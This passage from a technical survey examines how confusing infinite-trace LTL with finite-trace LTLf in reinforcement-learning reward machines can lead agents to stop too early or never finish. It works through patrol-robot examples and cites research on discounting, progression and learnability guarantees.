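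The opposite error also occurs. Tuli and colleagues found that the published code for GATA still counted an estimated future value after a game had ended. They fixed this and a second error, in which the code added the following step's reward to the target, and report that performance improved considerably. They present the two corrections together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the handling of endings alone.

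### Declared choices and machines without a logic

Some builders of reward machines state at the outset which logic they are using. In *DeepDFA*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) choose LTLf, which they describe as adequate for planning problems with a finite horizon, and translate each formula into a DFA with final states. They then use a reward machine whose output depends on its current state. In their example, an agent must always avoid lava and must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door, which gives the task a natural end.

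Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) also declare LTLf in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, but they separate the value of a finished trace from what is known during a run. Their method labels each part of a formula "true", "false" or, while its value is not yet certain, "open", much like the three-valued LTL that Bauer and Haslum discuss. If an agent has found one of two keys, the label for that key is "true" and the label for the whole task is "open". The alarm formula would remain "open" throughout a run, and the LTLf verdict would be available only at the end. The "open" label prevents a program from treating the value of an unfinished trace as the result of the task.

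Reward machines written by language models often aren't built from a formula, so no logic is declared. *ARM-FM* generates a machine from a task description and an image of the environment. The machine rewards subgoals, such as collecting keys and opening doors, on the way to a final objective. Parac and Ardon have a language model list the propositions that a set of tasks share. For each task, the model then writes machines for independent subtasks, which the system combines into one. In both systems, the machine's own states mark the end of the task.

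| Builder | Stated logic | What settles a run |
|---|---|---|
| Umili and colleagues | LTLf | Final states of a DFA |
| Brindise and colleagues | LTLf | All continuations agree, or the trace ends |
| Vaezipoor and colleagues | LTL on infinite traces | Progression to "true" or "false" |
| Xu and Fekri | LTL, trace length unstated | Progression, or the maximum episode length |
| Tuli and colleagues | LTL, trace length unstated | Progression to "true" or "false" |
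| *ARM-FM* | None for the generated machine | Final states in the machine |
| Parac and Ardon | None for the generated machine | Accepting and rejecting states in the machine |

Final states suit tasks such as opening a door, which end at a definite step. "Keep visiting room A" has no such step. A language model that writes a reward machine for this instruction could leave out the final state, as Toro Icarte and colleagues allow for endless tasks. But if all its example machines have a final state, it could plausibly mark the first visit to room A as the end. The machine would be well formed, and there would be no formula to recompile in the other logic, so a reviewer could detect the switch to a finite reading only by comparing the final state with the English instruction.

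## When does the mismatch make an agent stop too early?

An agent can stop too early only if it has some control over when the episode ends. Some environments include an action that ends the run. Others have terminal states that the agent can enter, such as a charging dock, and some reward machines end the episode as soon as they reach a particular state. If the formula describes an ongoing run but a program evaluates it in LTLf, an agent with this control can improve its result by choosing which step is the last.

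### A lamp that may fail

Suppose the patrol robot's task is G lamp, "keep the lamp on". The lamp is on at step 0, and at each later step it has a 2% chance of failing permanently. The robot can end the episode at any step, and it receives a reward of 1 at the end if the trace satisfies G lamp in LTLf.

If the robot stops at step 0, its trace is {lamp}, which satisfies the formula with probability 1. If it works a shift of 50 more steps, it satisfies the formula only if the lamp doesn't fail at any of them, which has probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

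| Further steps before the robot stops | Probability that the trace satisfies G lamp |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.02 |

The best policy is therefore to stop at once. This doesn't depend on the figure of 2%. Any trace that satisfies G lamp still satisfies it after we remove steps from its end, so stopping earlier never lowers the probability of satisfying the formula, and raises it if there is any risk of failure.

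Under LTL with the "end" padding, stopping at once violates the formula. The stopped run becomes {lamp}, {end}, {end}, …, so the lamp is off from the second step on and G lamp is false. An endless run fails too, because a lamp with a 2% chance of failure per step will fail eventually. The robot therefore can't succeed, but it gains nothing by stopping early. If the tool instead pads the run by repeating the last step, the lamp is on in every copy, G lamp is true, and stopping at once is again the best policy.

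Discounting also favors stopping early, even if the lamp never fails. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 1 at step 0 and about 0.61 at step 50. Other rewards can outweigh the incentive to stop. Ignoring the discount, a separate reward of more than 0.02 for each further step would be enough to keep the robot working, because one more step carries at most a 2% chance of losing a reward of 1.

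The timing of the reward can also reverse the incentive. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) uses an extension of LTLf and lets the reward at each step depend on the whole trace so far. If the lamp robot received a reward of 1 at every step at which its trace so far satisfied G lamp, it would receive 1 by stopping at once and about 32 on average by continuing for 50 more steps. For tasks that should be rewarded only for a complete trace, the paper adds a stop action and a proposition that marks the run as done, which puts the lamp robot back in the situation in the table.

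The robot can still stop too early if the reward waits for the formula to become "true" or "false". Under the progression reward of Vaezipoor and colleagues, it gets −1 when the lamp fails and 0 while the formula is unsettled. If the robot can end the episode itself, stopping immediately earns 0, while continuing for 50 steps earns −0.64 on average. The reward comes from an LTL formula, but the program treats an unfinished run as neutral instead of as a violation.

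### A hazard to avoid

If the robot's task is instead G ¬hazard, "never enter the stairwell", and every further step carries a 2% chance of slipping into it, the probabilities are the same as for the lamp, and stopping at once is again the best policy. This time the padded LTL reading gives the same result, because the robot is not in the stairwell during the padding.

The fault is a missing requirement. The owner wanted the robot to patrol while avoiding the stairwell, but specified only that it avoid the stairwell. A robot that can safely stand still satisfies G ¬hazard by doing so, even in an endless run. If the robot starts outside room B, adding F B ("visit room B at some point") rules out stopping at the first step under every reading.

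The table gives the value of each formula when the episode ends after one step.

| Formula | The only step | LTLf | LTL with "end" padding | LTL with last step repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G lamp | {lamp} | true | false | true |
| GF A | {A} | true | false | true |
| G ¬hazard | { } | true | true | true |
| G ¬hazard ∧ F B | { } | false | false | false |
| G(alarm → F reset) | { } | true | true | true |

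The alarm formula has the same values as G ¬hazard, but the two tasks differ in what happens after the robot stops. A robot parked outside the stairwell stays outside, whereas alarms can still go off in the building after the robot stops, and nobody resets them. Padding leaves those alarms out, so comparing LTLf with a padded trace does not reveal that the robot stopped too early.

### Ending at the first accepting state

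On a finite trace, GF A means only that the robot is in room A at the last step, so a single visit at the end is enough. Suppose room A is five steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. Walking there and stopping earns about 0.95. A patrol that returns to A many times and ends there at step 100 earns about 0.37, and a patrol that ends in room B earns nothing.

The robot may also stop too early because the reward machine ends the episode. A builder could compile the formula into a DFA, give the reward when the DFA first reaches an accepting state, and end the episode there. In the two-state automaton for G(alarm → F reset), the accepting state is *clear*, where no alarm is pending. If no alarm goes off at step 0, the automaton is in *clear* after that step, so the robot receives its reward and the episode ends. If an alarm goes off at step 0, the robot has to reset it once. Either way, the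 robot doesn't have to respond to any later alarm.

An agent that stops at the first accepting state only needs some prefix of its run to satisfy the formula. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) distinguishes this use of an LTLf formula from a stricter one, in which every prefix must satisfy it. Applying both to the robot's tasks gives the following meanings.

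| Formula | LTL, endless run | Some prefix satisfies it in LTLf | Every prefix satisfies it in LTLf |
|---|---|---|---|
| G lamp | The lamp is on at every step | The lamp is on at the first step | The lamp is on at every step |
| G ¬hazard | The robot never enters the stairwell | It is outside at the first step | It never enters the stairwell |
| GF A | It is in room A infinitely often | It is in room A at least once | It never leaves room A |
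| G(alarm → F reset) | Every alarm gets a reset in time | An alarm at the first step gets a reset | Every alarm gets a reset at the same step |

Requiring every prefix to satisfy the formula restores the LTL meaning of G lamp and G ¬hazard. For the other two tasks, GF A and the alarm formula, this requirement is too strong, and requiring only some prefix to satisfy the formula is too weak. Rewriting the formulas would not help. According to *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties*, the "some prefix" requirement can express exactly the LTL properties that a finite prefix can confirm, and the "every prefix" requirement exactly those that a finite prefix can refute. GF A and the alarm formula are in neither class, because no finite prefix confirms or refutes them.

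A machine that uses the method of Vaezipoor and colleagues waits until no later step can change whether the formula is true, so it would not end a patrol at the first quiet step or reward the robot for having had no alarms so far.

Xu and Fekri's rule could reward an agent for ending an episode early, depending on how it is implemented. They grant the reward for G ¬lake at the maximum episode length, but they also write that the formula counts as satisfied if it is not false "at the end of an episode", and their episodes can end sooner in a terminal state. If a program gave the reward at every ending, an agent could collect it by going straight to a terminal state. For G ¬lake, the problem would again be a requirement missing from the formula, since the padded LTL reading also accepts the early ending. For G lamp, only the finite reading would justify the reward. Their description doesn't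 indicate that any agent learned to do this.

### Tasks where the agent should choose the end

Stopping at the first opportunity is correct for a task that the agent can complete. In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) compute policies for such tasks when actions have random effects. They count a run as satisfying an LTLf formula if at least one of its prefixes does. They compare this to a system that can "declare its execution complete after satisfying its goals".

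One of their two methods gives the agent an explicit way to make that declaration:

1. They add a terminate action, available in every state, which takes the agent to a new state where it remains forever.
2. They translate the LTLf formula into LTL with an *alive* proposition, as Spot does, and require the agent to satisfy the original task while alive and then to terminate.
3. A standard LTL tool finds the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the translated formula.

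Wells and colleagues prove that this maximum equals the highest probability of satisfying the LTLf formula in the original environment, so the terminate action does not make any task easier than their definition allows. Their other method builds a DFA and looks for the policy most likely to reach an accepting state. That rule fails for the alarm formula when the owner wants an ongoing patrol, but here it correctly implements their definition.

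In the main test, a robot on a grid has to reach several goals in any order while avoiding certain cells. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.69 and otherwise stays put or slips in another direction. After it reaches the last goal, moving again can only increase its risk of slipping into a forbidden cell, so it should stop.

Given G lamp, the same software would return a policy that terminates at once, with a satisfaction probability of 1. Given GF A, it would send the robot to room A and terminate there. Both answers are correct in LTLf. Wells and colleagues recommend LTLf for tasks "to be completed in finite time" and give "globally eventually resources are granted" as an example of an infinite-trace property. They also tested their methods on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about sharing resources. They note that the puzzle's usual specifications are about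 infinite traces, and they wrote finite-trace ones for the test instead, such as every philosopher eating at least once.

### Winning by breaking an assumption

An agent can also stop too early because of how the formula describes the environment. In synthesis, a program computes a strategy that must satisfy a formula whatever the environment does. Designers often write the formula as "assumption → goal", so that the agent has to reach the goal only if the environment behaves as expected. But the implication is also true whenever the assumption is false. If the agent chooses when the trace ends, it may be able to satisfy the formula without reaching the goal, by stopping at a point where the assumption is false.

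In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith describe a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean a living room and a bedroom but must not vacuum a room while a cat is in it. The task is impossible if the cat can stay in a dirty room forever, so the designer assumes that the cat eventually leaves each room. The intended strategy is to clean the room without the cat, wait for the cat to move, and then clean the other room.

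The robot can now win by ending the run after one step. The cat is in one of the rooms at that step, and on a one-step trace it never leaves. The assumption is false, so the implication is true, and both rooms can stay dirty.

A strong next in the assumption creates the same loophole. Put into the patrol robot's terms, one of the paper's examples assumes that an alarm, once it goes off, keeps ringing:

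G(alarm → X alarm)

The goal is ¬alarm ∧ lamp, which means that at the first step there is no alarm and the lamp is on. At each step the environment decides about the alarm, and then the robot decides about its lamp and whether to stop. The robot should not be able to guarantee this goal, since the environment can start with an alarm and let it ring forever. But suppose it switches on the lamp and stops at once:

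| Environment's first move | Goal | Assumption with X | Implication with X | Assumption with WX | Implication with WX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | true | true | true | true | true |
| Alarm | false | false | true | true | false |

With strong next, an alarm at the last step violates the assumption because no next step exists, so the robot wins in both rows. With weak next, the same alarm doesn't violate the assumption, so the robot correctly loses in the second row.

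Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith prove that this repair works for every assumption that is a safe formula. Once each X in the assumption is replaced with WX (weak next), the LTLf implication has a winning strategy exactly when the intended problem has one. With weak next, a safe formula that is false on a finite trace stays false however the trace continues, so the environment has really broken the assumption.

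The repair does not extend to assumptions in general. Their counterexample is the assumption that something is false at the first step and becomes true later, which for an alarm is ¬alarm ∧ F alarm. An agent that stops after one step makes this formula false whatever the environment does, and the formula contains no "next" to replace. The vacuum cleaner's assumptions already use weak next wherever they refer to the next step, and its loophole comes from "eventually".

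For such cases, Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith read the assumption in LTL, over the whole infinite run, and the goal in LTLf, over the part that the agent chooses. Whenever the environment satisfies the assumption, the agent must eventually stop with the goal achieved. The cat can now leave after the robot stops, so the robot can no longer avoid cleaning by stopping after one step. This solution uses both logics in one problem, but the designer declares which logic applies to each part.

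Reading the assumption in LTL also changes how long the agent may need. If an ordinary LTLf specification has a winning strategy, it has one that always finishes within a fixed number of steps. Under the assumption that the cat eventually leaves, there may be no such limit, because the cat can stay for any finite time.

*Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) instead keeps both the assumption and the goal in LTLf. It allows an assumption only if the environment has a strategy that makes it true no matter when the agent stops. For such assumptions, the paper proves that the agent can guarantee the implication from assumption to goal exactly when it can reach the goal against every environment that guarantees the assumption in this sense. This condition excludes "the cat eventually leaves each room" and ¬alarm ∧ F alarm, because the agent can stop after one step.

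This check does not exclude G(alarm → X alarm). The environment can guarantee this formula only by never starting an alarm, because the agent could stop at the first ring. An assumption meant to keep alarms ringing therefore amounts to assuming that no alarm ever starts. A designer who uses this check still has to choose the right "next".

Assumptions of the form GF can also make an agent stop too early. The formula GF open is meant to express that the door opens again and again, but in LTLf it means that the door is open at the last step. An agent can therefore falsify the assumption by stopping while the door is closed. Reading the assumption in LTL avoids this. *LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions* (2019) studies such recurring conditions for agents with LTLf goals.

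### Evidence from trained agents

No published training run appears to change only the logic while keeping the environment, formula and learning algorithm the same. The calculations and proofs establish which policies are best or which strategies win, but it is unknown how often a learning agent learns to stop early because of the mismatch.

Researchers have also studied early stopping that has other causes. In imitation learning, an agent learns from demonstrations, often by first inferring a reward function from them. *DERAIL* (2020), which presents a collection of small diagnostic environments, reports that many implementations wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. The agent then does best by ending the episode quickly if the inferred rewards are negative everywhere else, and by continuing as long as possible if they are positive. Two of the tasks test for this bias. In both, the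 agent can alternate between two states until the time limit or move to a terminal state, and the true reward is +1 per step in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards early endings does well when the reward is −1 and badly when it is +1.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same bias, which may lead an agent to end an episode as fast as it can instead of completing its task. These cases support the idea that the reward at the end of an episode can give an agent an incentive to stop. They involve no temporal-logic formula, so they don't show how common the semantics mismatch is.

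A closer comparison comes from a vacuity audit by Bacchiani. A policy satisfies a clause vacuously if the clause makes no difference to its success. The main experiment uses FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The full formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Its last clause has the same form as the patrol robot's alarm formula. If the agent steps on a square labelled *act*, it must later visit one labelled *reset*. The agent can reach the goal in eight moves either by crossing *act* and *reset* or by avoiding *act*.

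To tell them apart, Bacchiani checks whether a successful trace would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. The route that avoids *act* would, so it satisfies the clause vacuously. The audit then compares each policy with others that have about the same success rate and task reward. A positive excess in the table means that policies trained with that reward satisfied the clause vacuously more often than comparable ones. Each row summarises 50 training runs.

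| Reward during training | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end if the trace satisfies the formula | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 |
| The same, plus a reward for progress towards satisfying it | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 |
| The game's own reward only | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 |

With a reward only for final satisfaction, 44 of the 50 runs had a positive excess. A route that used the clause was equally good, so the map did not force this result. The result persisted when Bacchiani changed the size of the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings, but it comes from one small environment. In a taxi task with a similar maintenance clause, every trained policy avoided the situation that would have required a return visit, whichever reward it had. In an office delivery task, policies differed in which part of the formula they used, but the type of reward did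 not explain the differences.

The audit shows that trained agents can satisfy a clause of the form G(p → F q) by never letting p happen, but it does not show that they stop early, because every episode has a fixed length and every formula is in LTLf. The FrozenLake agent avoids *act* by choosing another route. The patrol robot cannot prevent an alarm, so the corresponding shortcut would be to end the episode before one goes off. A learner that could end episodes would plausibly do this, but the agents in the experiment could not.

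The audit's measure would not catch every early stop either. If the patrol robot stops before the first alarm, the measure correctly shows that the reset clause did not matter. But if the lamp robot stops at step 0, the measure counts *lamp* as having mattered, since G lamp would be false if the lamp could not be on. It likewise counts *A* as having mattered when the task is GF A and the robot makes a single visit to room A and stops there. In both of these cases, the agent has exercised the formula as LTLf defines it, and the fault is in the choice of logic.

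Bacchiani also proves that if one formula is stronger than another and some policy satisfies the stronger one with probability 1, that policy is optimal for both. If agents trained on the two formulas behave differently, the difference may then only reflect how the learner chose among equally good policies. A comparison of LTL with LTLf has the same problem whenever one policy is best under both readings, as stopping at once is for G ¬hazard. Bacchiani avoided this problem in a control experiment by training agents on two objectives that no policy could satisfy together, one requiring a visit to *act* and the other forbidding it. In all 50 runs for each objective, the agent learned to satisfy it, and the two groups behaved clearly differently. The missing experiment, a training run that isolates the swap, would likewise need a task in which no policy is best under both logics.

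## When does the mismatch keep an agent from finishing?

An agent can fail to finish either by never doing what the instruction asks or by doing it and then never ending the episode. Four combinations of formula, reward and episode can lead to one of these failures.

| Combination | What the agent does | Role of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A task that only endless runs satisfy, with an LTLf reward at the end | Nothing in particular, because every policy earns the same | Causes it |
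| A task that should end, with a reward at every accepting step | Reaches the goal and stays there | Causes it, though a careless reward can do the same without any logic |
| An episode that ends only when the formula becomes "true" or "false" | Carries on to the time limit | Causes it if the task has a natural end |
| "Eventually" with no deadline and no discount | May put off the goal forever | Makes it worse |

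These behaviours follow from the definitions and the reward rules, but none of the papers below reports a trained agent that failed to finish because someone swapped the two logics.

### A reward that no run can earn

On finite traces, GF A ∧ GF B ("keep visiting A and B") requires the robot to be in both rooms at the last step, which is impossible because the rooms don't overlap. Suppose a builder compiles the formula into a DFA and gives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the DFA accepts. A robot that patrols perfectly for 1,000 steps gets 0, and so does one that never leaves its charging dock, so the reward doesn't favor either behavior. The mismatch alone causes this failure, since the same patrol, continued forever, satisfies the formula in LTL.

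The builder may not notice the mismatch, because a hard but possible task also gives no reward until the agent first succeeds by luck. The builder would naturally respond by training the agent longer or having it explore more, but neither can help.

Small changes to the reward can affect when the robot stops without giving it a reason to patrol. If each step gives a reward of −0.01 and the robot can end the episode, it does best by stopping at once. If the builder instead gives −1 for a rejected trace and discounts by 0.99 per step, the return is −1 for stopping at step 0, about −0.37 for stopping at step 100, and 0 for never stopping. The robot then does best by never ending the episode, whether it patrols or not.

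### A reward for every accepting step

*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common approach for tasks that really are endless. The builder converts the formula into a type of Büchi automaton and gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the automaton visits an accepting state. This suits an endless patrol such as GF A.

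Now suppose a builder uses the same reward for F goal, in a task that should end at the goal. Once the robot reaches the goal, the automaton enters its accepting state and never leaves. The robot also has a "done" action, which pays 1 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the goal forever is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

The robot therefore never chooses "done", which would need a reward above 100 to be the better choice. A time limit doesn't change the robot's choice. If there is no reward after the limit, staying is worth about 87 with 200 steps left and still 1.99 with two steps left.

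Under LTL, the robot satisfies F goal however long it stays at the goal. But a delivery robot that behaves this way stands at the customer's door and never takes its next job. The mistake is using an infinite-trace reward for a task that ends, though a programmer who has never heard of LTL could make the same mistake by rewarding the robot for each step at the goal.

Toro Icarte and colleagues define reward machines so that the reward is zero forever once the machine reaches a terminal state, so their coffee task gives a reward only once. Other definitions leave more for the builder to decide. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes converting safe, co-safe and finite-trace formulas into machines that give a reward of 1 on accepting transitions and 0 on all others, but its definition of a reward machine lists no terminal states. If the builder counts the loop at the accepting state as an accepting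 transition, the machine gives a reward on every later step.

A different discount removes the advantage of lingering but doesn't give the robot a reason to finish. In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) give a small reward r at each accepting step and multiply all later rewards by 1 − r. With r fixed at 0.1, staying at the goal forever is worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which adds up to 1. A "done" action worth 1 would then be exactly as good as staying, whenever the robot chose it. Their method is meant for endless tasks, which need no such action.

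### A verdict that never comes

The progression rule of Vaezipoor and colleagues ends an episode once the formula progresses to true or false. GF A ("visit A infinitely often") never does either, so an agent patrolling for it continues until the time limit. That is correct behaviour for an endless task, and the only problem is that the agent gets no reward for it.

The same rule also affects tasks that most people would consider finite. One of Vaezipoor and colleagues' own examples is an instruction to go to a red square and then a green one without touching a blue one:

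F(red ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬blue

After the agent visits the red square, F green ∧ G ¬blue remains. After it visits the green square, only G ¬blue remains, and no further step can make that true, because the agent could still touch a blue square later. Under the paper's reward rule, an agent that has made both visits and avoided blue gets 0, and the episode continues. From then on, the formula can only be resolved by touching a blue square, which makes it false and gives a reward of −1. An agent that stands still on an uncoloured square also gets 0.

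In LTLf, a trace that ends on the green square satisfies the formula, so the mismatch is the cause if the author had such a trace in mind. But switching to LTLf is not enough if the software still waits for a verdict before it ends the episode, because in LTLf the verdict comes only when the trace ends. Either something else has to end the episode, or the formula's truth value has to be fixed once the agent reaches the goal. If each square has only one colour, the version ¬blue U (red ∧ (¬blue U green)) has this property, because it no longer requires the agent to avoid blue after reaching the green square.

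Giving the reward late is a weak substitute because discounting shrinks it. Xu and Fekri propose this for formulas that have not settled, as do Vaezipoor and colleagues. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 at the start. After a million steps, it is worth less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, which no learned estimate could distinguish from zero.

Abate and colleagues solve the problem for endless tasks by storing two formulas in each automaton state: the usual remainder after progression, and the part of the task that has to happen again and again, which for GF A is F A. Each time the robot visits room A, this second formula becomes true, the automaton signals acceptance, and the formula resets. The robot can therefore earn a reward for each visit without the software treating the patrol as complete.

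### "Eventually" without a deadline

In LTL, F B ("visit room B at some point") is true whether the robot arrives at step 5 or step 5 million. If satisfying it earns a reward of 1 and there is no discount, every run that reaches B has the same return.

This can keep the robot out of room B forever. Suppose it stands at the door and can either enter or wait. Entering now is worth 1, and so is waiting one step before entering, so the two actions tie at every step even with perfect estimates. A policy that always breaks the tie by waiting never enters and earns 0.

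LTLf sets a deadline only if something other than the agent fixes the last step. With a limit of 100 steps, the robot can wait, but not past step 100. If the robot chooses when to stop, LTLf sets no deadline either, so this kind of delay can happen without the mismatch. But the mismatch makes the delay worse when someone writes F B for episodes of fixed length and the reward follows LTL, because the deadline disappears.

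Discounting breaks the tie because each step of waiting now reduces the robot's reward by 1%. It also changes which policy is best. Suppose a shortcut leads to room B in 5 steps but leaves the robot stuck 20% of the time, while a long corridor takes 50 steps and always gets it there.

| Objective | Value of the shortcut | Value of the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of F B in LTL | 0.80 | 1 |
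| Reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by 0.99 per step | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Probability of F B in LTLf, limit of 100 steps | 0.80 | 1 |
| Probability of F B in LTLf, limit of 30 steps | 0.80 | 0 |

The discounted robot takes the risky shortcut even when it has plenty of time for the corridor.

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) study a version of LTL with the discount built into the temporal operators. With discount factor λ, "eventually p" has value λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n, and 0 if it never does. "Always p" has value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never fails. The value of a conjunction is the lower of its two parts' values.

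Discounting rewards prompt success and late failure, but it can also cause a delay when two requirements conflict. Suppose the robot has to switch off its lamp to enter room B, and its task is "always lamp and eventually B" with λ = 0.99. If it enters at once, "always lamp" has a value of 0, and if it never enters, "eventually B" has a value of 0. The best plan is to wait 69 steps, until the two values meet at about 0.5, and then enter. In LTL the task is impossible, so every policy is worth 0, whereas the discounted version gives the robot a definite plan that includes a wait the task doesn't require.

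### What an endless objective needs

If the task really is endless, a faithful reward has to rank policies by the probability that their infinite runs satisfy the formula. A discounted reward for each accepting step doesn't always do this. Suppose one robot stays in room A for 50 steps, then falls down the stairwell and never gets out, while a second visits room A once every 100 steps forever, starting at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first earns about 39.5 and the second about 0.58, although only the second satisfies GF A. Abate and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point to more sophisticated objectives that correct for it.

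Shao and Kwiatkowska measured how much the maximum reward and discount factor matter. In one of their grids, an easy route passes several accepting states and then leads to a dead end, while the best policy has to go through a gate that opens onto the right path only some of the time. Their method learned the best policy with a maximum reward of 0.1 per accepting step and a discount factor of 0.99, but failed to learn it when they raised the maximum reward to 0.5 or lowered the discount factor to 0.9. They ran each experiment 100 times and computed the exact probability that the learned policy satisfied the formula. These settings caused the failures, and no finite reading was involved.

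Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that suitable settings always exist, but finding them requires some knowledge of the environment, such as the number of states and the smallest nonzero transition probability. Alur, Bansal and colleagues had already shown in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that some such limitation is unavoidable. If the environment stays unchanged and its transition probabilities are unknown, no method can translate every LTL formula into a discounted reward machine whose best policies are also best for the formula.

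Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use the long-run average reward instead. If rₖ is the reward at step k, the value of a policy is

lim inf (as t → ∞) of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t]

Here E is the expected value over the policy's runs, and "lim inf" is the lowest level the average keeps returning to, in case it never settles. By the main theorem, every LTL formula can be translated into a reward machine such that any policy with the highest long-run average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The translation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. The theorem also covers the ω-regular objectives, a larger class that includes everything LTL can express.

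The machine works as follows:

1. It runs an automaton for the formula alongside the environment and records every transition that the agent has made so far.
2. From this record, it identifies groups of states in which the agent could apparently stay forever and satisfy the formula. Within each group, it assigns one action to each state.
3. It pays 1 for every step that the agent spends in such a group, as long as the agent takes the assigned actions, and 0 otherwise.
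4. If the agent deviates, payment stops until it discovers a new transition, which may change the groups.

The assigned actions prevent one way an agent can fail to finish. For GF A, a group might contain both room A and the corridor outside. If the machine gave a reward for every step in the group, a robot could stand in the corridor forever and collect the maximum reward without ever visiting room A again.

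The reward machine also needs its memory. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that makes one visit has the same long-run average reward as a car that never goes, because one step doesn't change an average over infinitely many. A reward machine can distinguish the two cases by giving a reward of 1 on every step after the first visit and ending those rewards if there is a second visit.

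This construction preserves the meaning of LTL, including its lack of deadlines. A robot that visits room B after a million steps has the same long-run average reward as one that goes at once, so using the average does not prevent the delay described above. Like the reward for every accepting step, the average-based reward also continues forever, so it is the wrong reward for a delivery that should end.

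The machine's size is exponential in general, although it shrinks to the size of the automaton if the builder knows which transitions are possible. The machine also has to read the environment's states and the agent's actions. Alur, Bansal and colleagues had proved that a machine reading only propositions cannot work for all LTL formulas.

### Which formulas can be learned with a guarantee

Le and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can learn optimal policies for LTL formulas "in the limit". It runs a standard learner for discounted rewards repeatedly, using a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and an error tolerance of 1/k in round k. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy it produces is optimal. But nobody can tell when that round has come, so someone who stops training has no guarantee that the current policy is optimal.

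*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that for most formulas no algorithm can do better. It uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard, in which the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best one. The number of samples it uses may depend on the size of the environment but not on its unknown transition probabilities.

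They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps, H, after which its truth value is always settled. "The lamp is on now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. F B, G lamp, GF A and the alarm formula are not finitary.

The proof for F h, "eventually reach state h", uses an agent in a state g with two actions. One action moves it to h with probability p, and the other moves it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. It doesn't know which action is which, and until it has seen one of these moves, it can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that the number of samples N must satisfy

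N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a failure probability of 10%, this gives the following minimum.

| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

Any number of samples the user sets in advance is too few if p is small enough. Yang and colleagues construct a pair of environments that poses the same difficulty for every other non-finitary formula.

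They also tested several published algorithms on this example, with p between 0.001 and 0.1 and up to 100,000 samples. For the algorithm whose results they plot, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as samples increased, but reaching 90% took many more samples when p was smaller. The other algorithms behaved similarly.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but agents may still succeed in a particular one. Shao and Kwiatkowska's agents learned an endless task in an office with icy patches, using fixed limits on the reward and discount. They had to avoid obstacles while either patrolling between two places or writing letters and then patrolling between two others.

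Discounting restores the guarantee by making rare events matter less. Suppose the robot must never enter the stairwell and can choose between two corridors. One is safe, and in the other it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping into the stairwell at each step. In LTL, staying in the safe corridor satisfies the formula with probability 1 and staying in the other satisfies it with probability 0, so the learner has to detect a very small difference in the chance of slipping. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, the safe corridor is worth 1 and the dangerous one about 0.99, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.02 can choose either. Alur, Bastani and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable, but the robot may end up in the corridor where it will eventually slip into the stairwell.

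A finite reading is another way to obtain a guarantee. Shao and Kwiatkowska remark that many researchers have turned to restricted finite variants because full LTL is difficult to learn. Alur, Bastani and colleagues describe combining LTLf with a fixed time horizon as an alternative to discounting. This allows simple algorithms and ordinary finite automata, but loses the distinction between GF p and FG p.

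The fixed horizon makes LTLf formulas learnable because it turns every one of them into a finitary formula. After H steps, the trace is complete and the formula is true or false. If the agent could take any number of steps to reach h and then stop, it would face the same two unlabelled actions and the same lower bound, even with an LTLf formula.

A practitioner who wants guarantees therefore has a good reason to set a time limit and switch to LTLf. For "visit room B", this yields a sensible task with a deadline. But if the task is GF A ∧ GF B and the practitioner keeps the formula unchanged, every policy succeeds with probability 0. The objective is then PAC-learnable only because every policy is optimal, including one that never moves the robot from its dock.

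## How can the mismatch be found and repaired before training?

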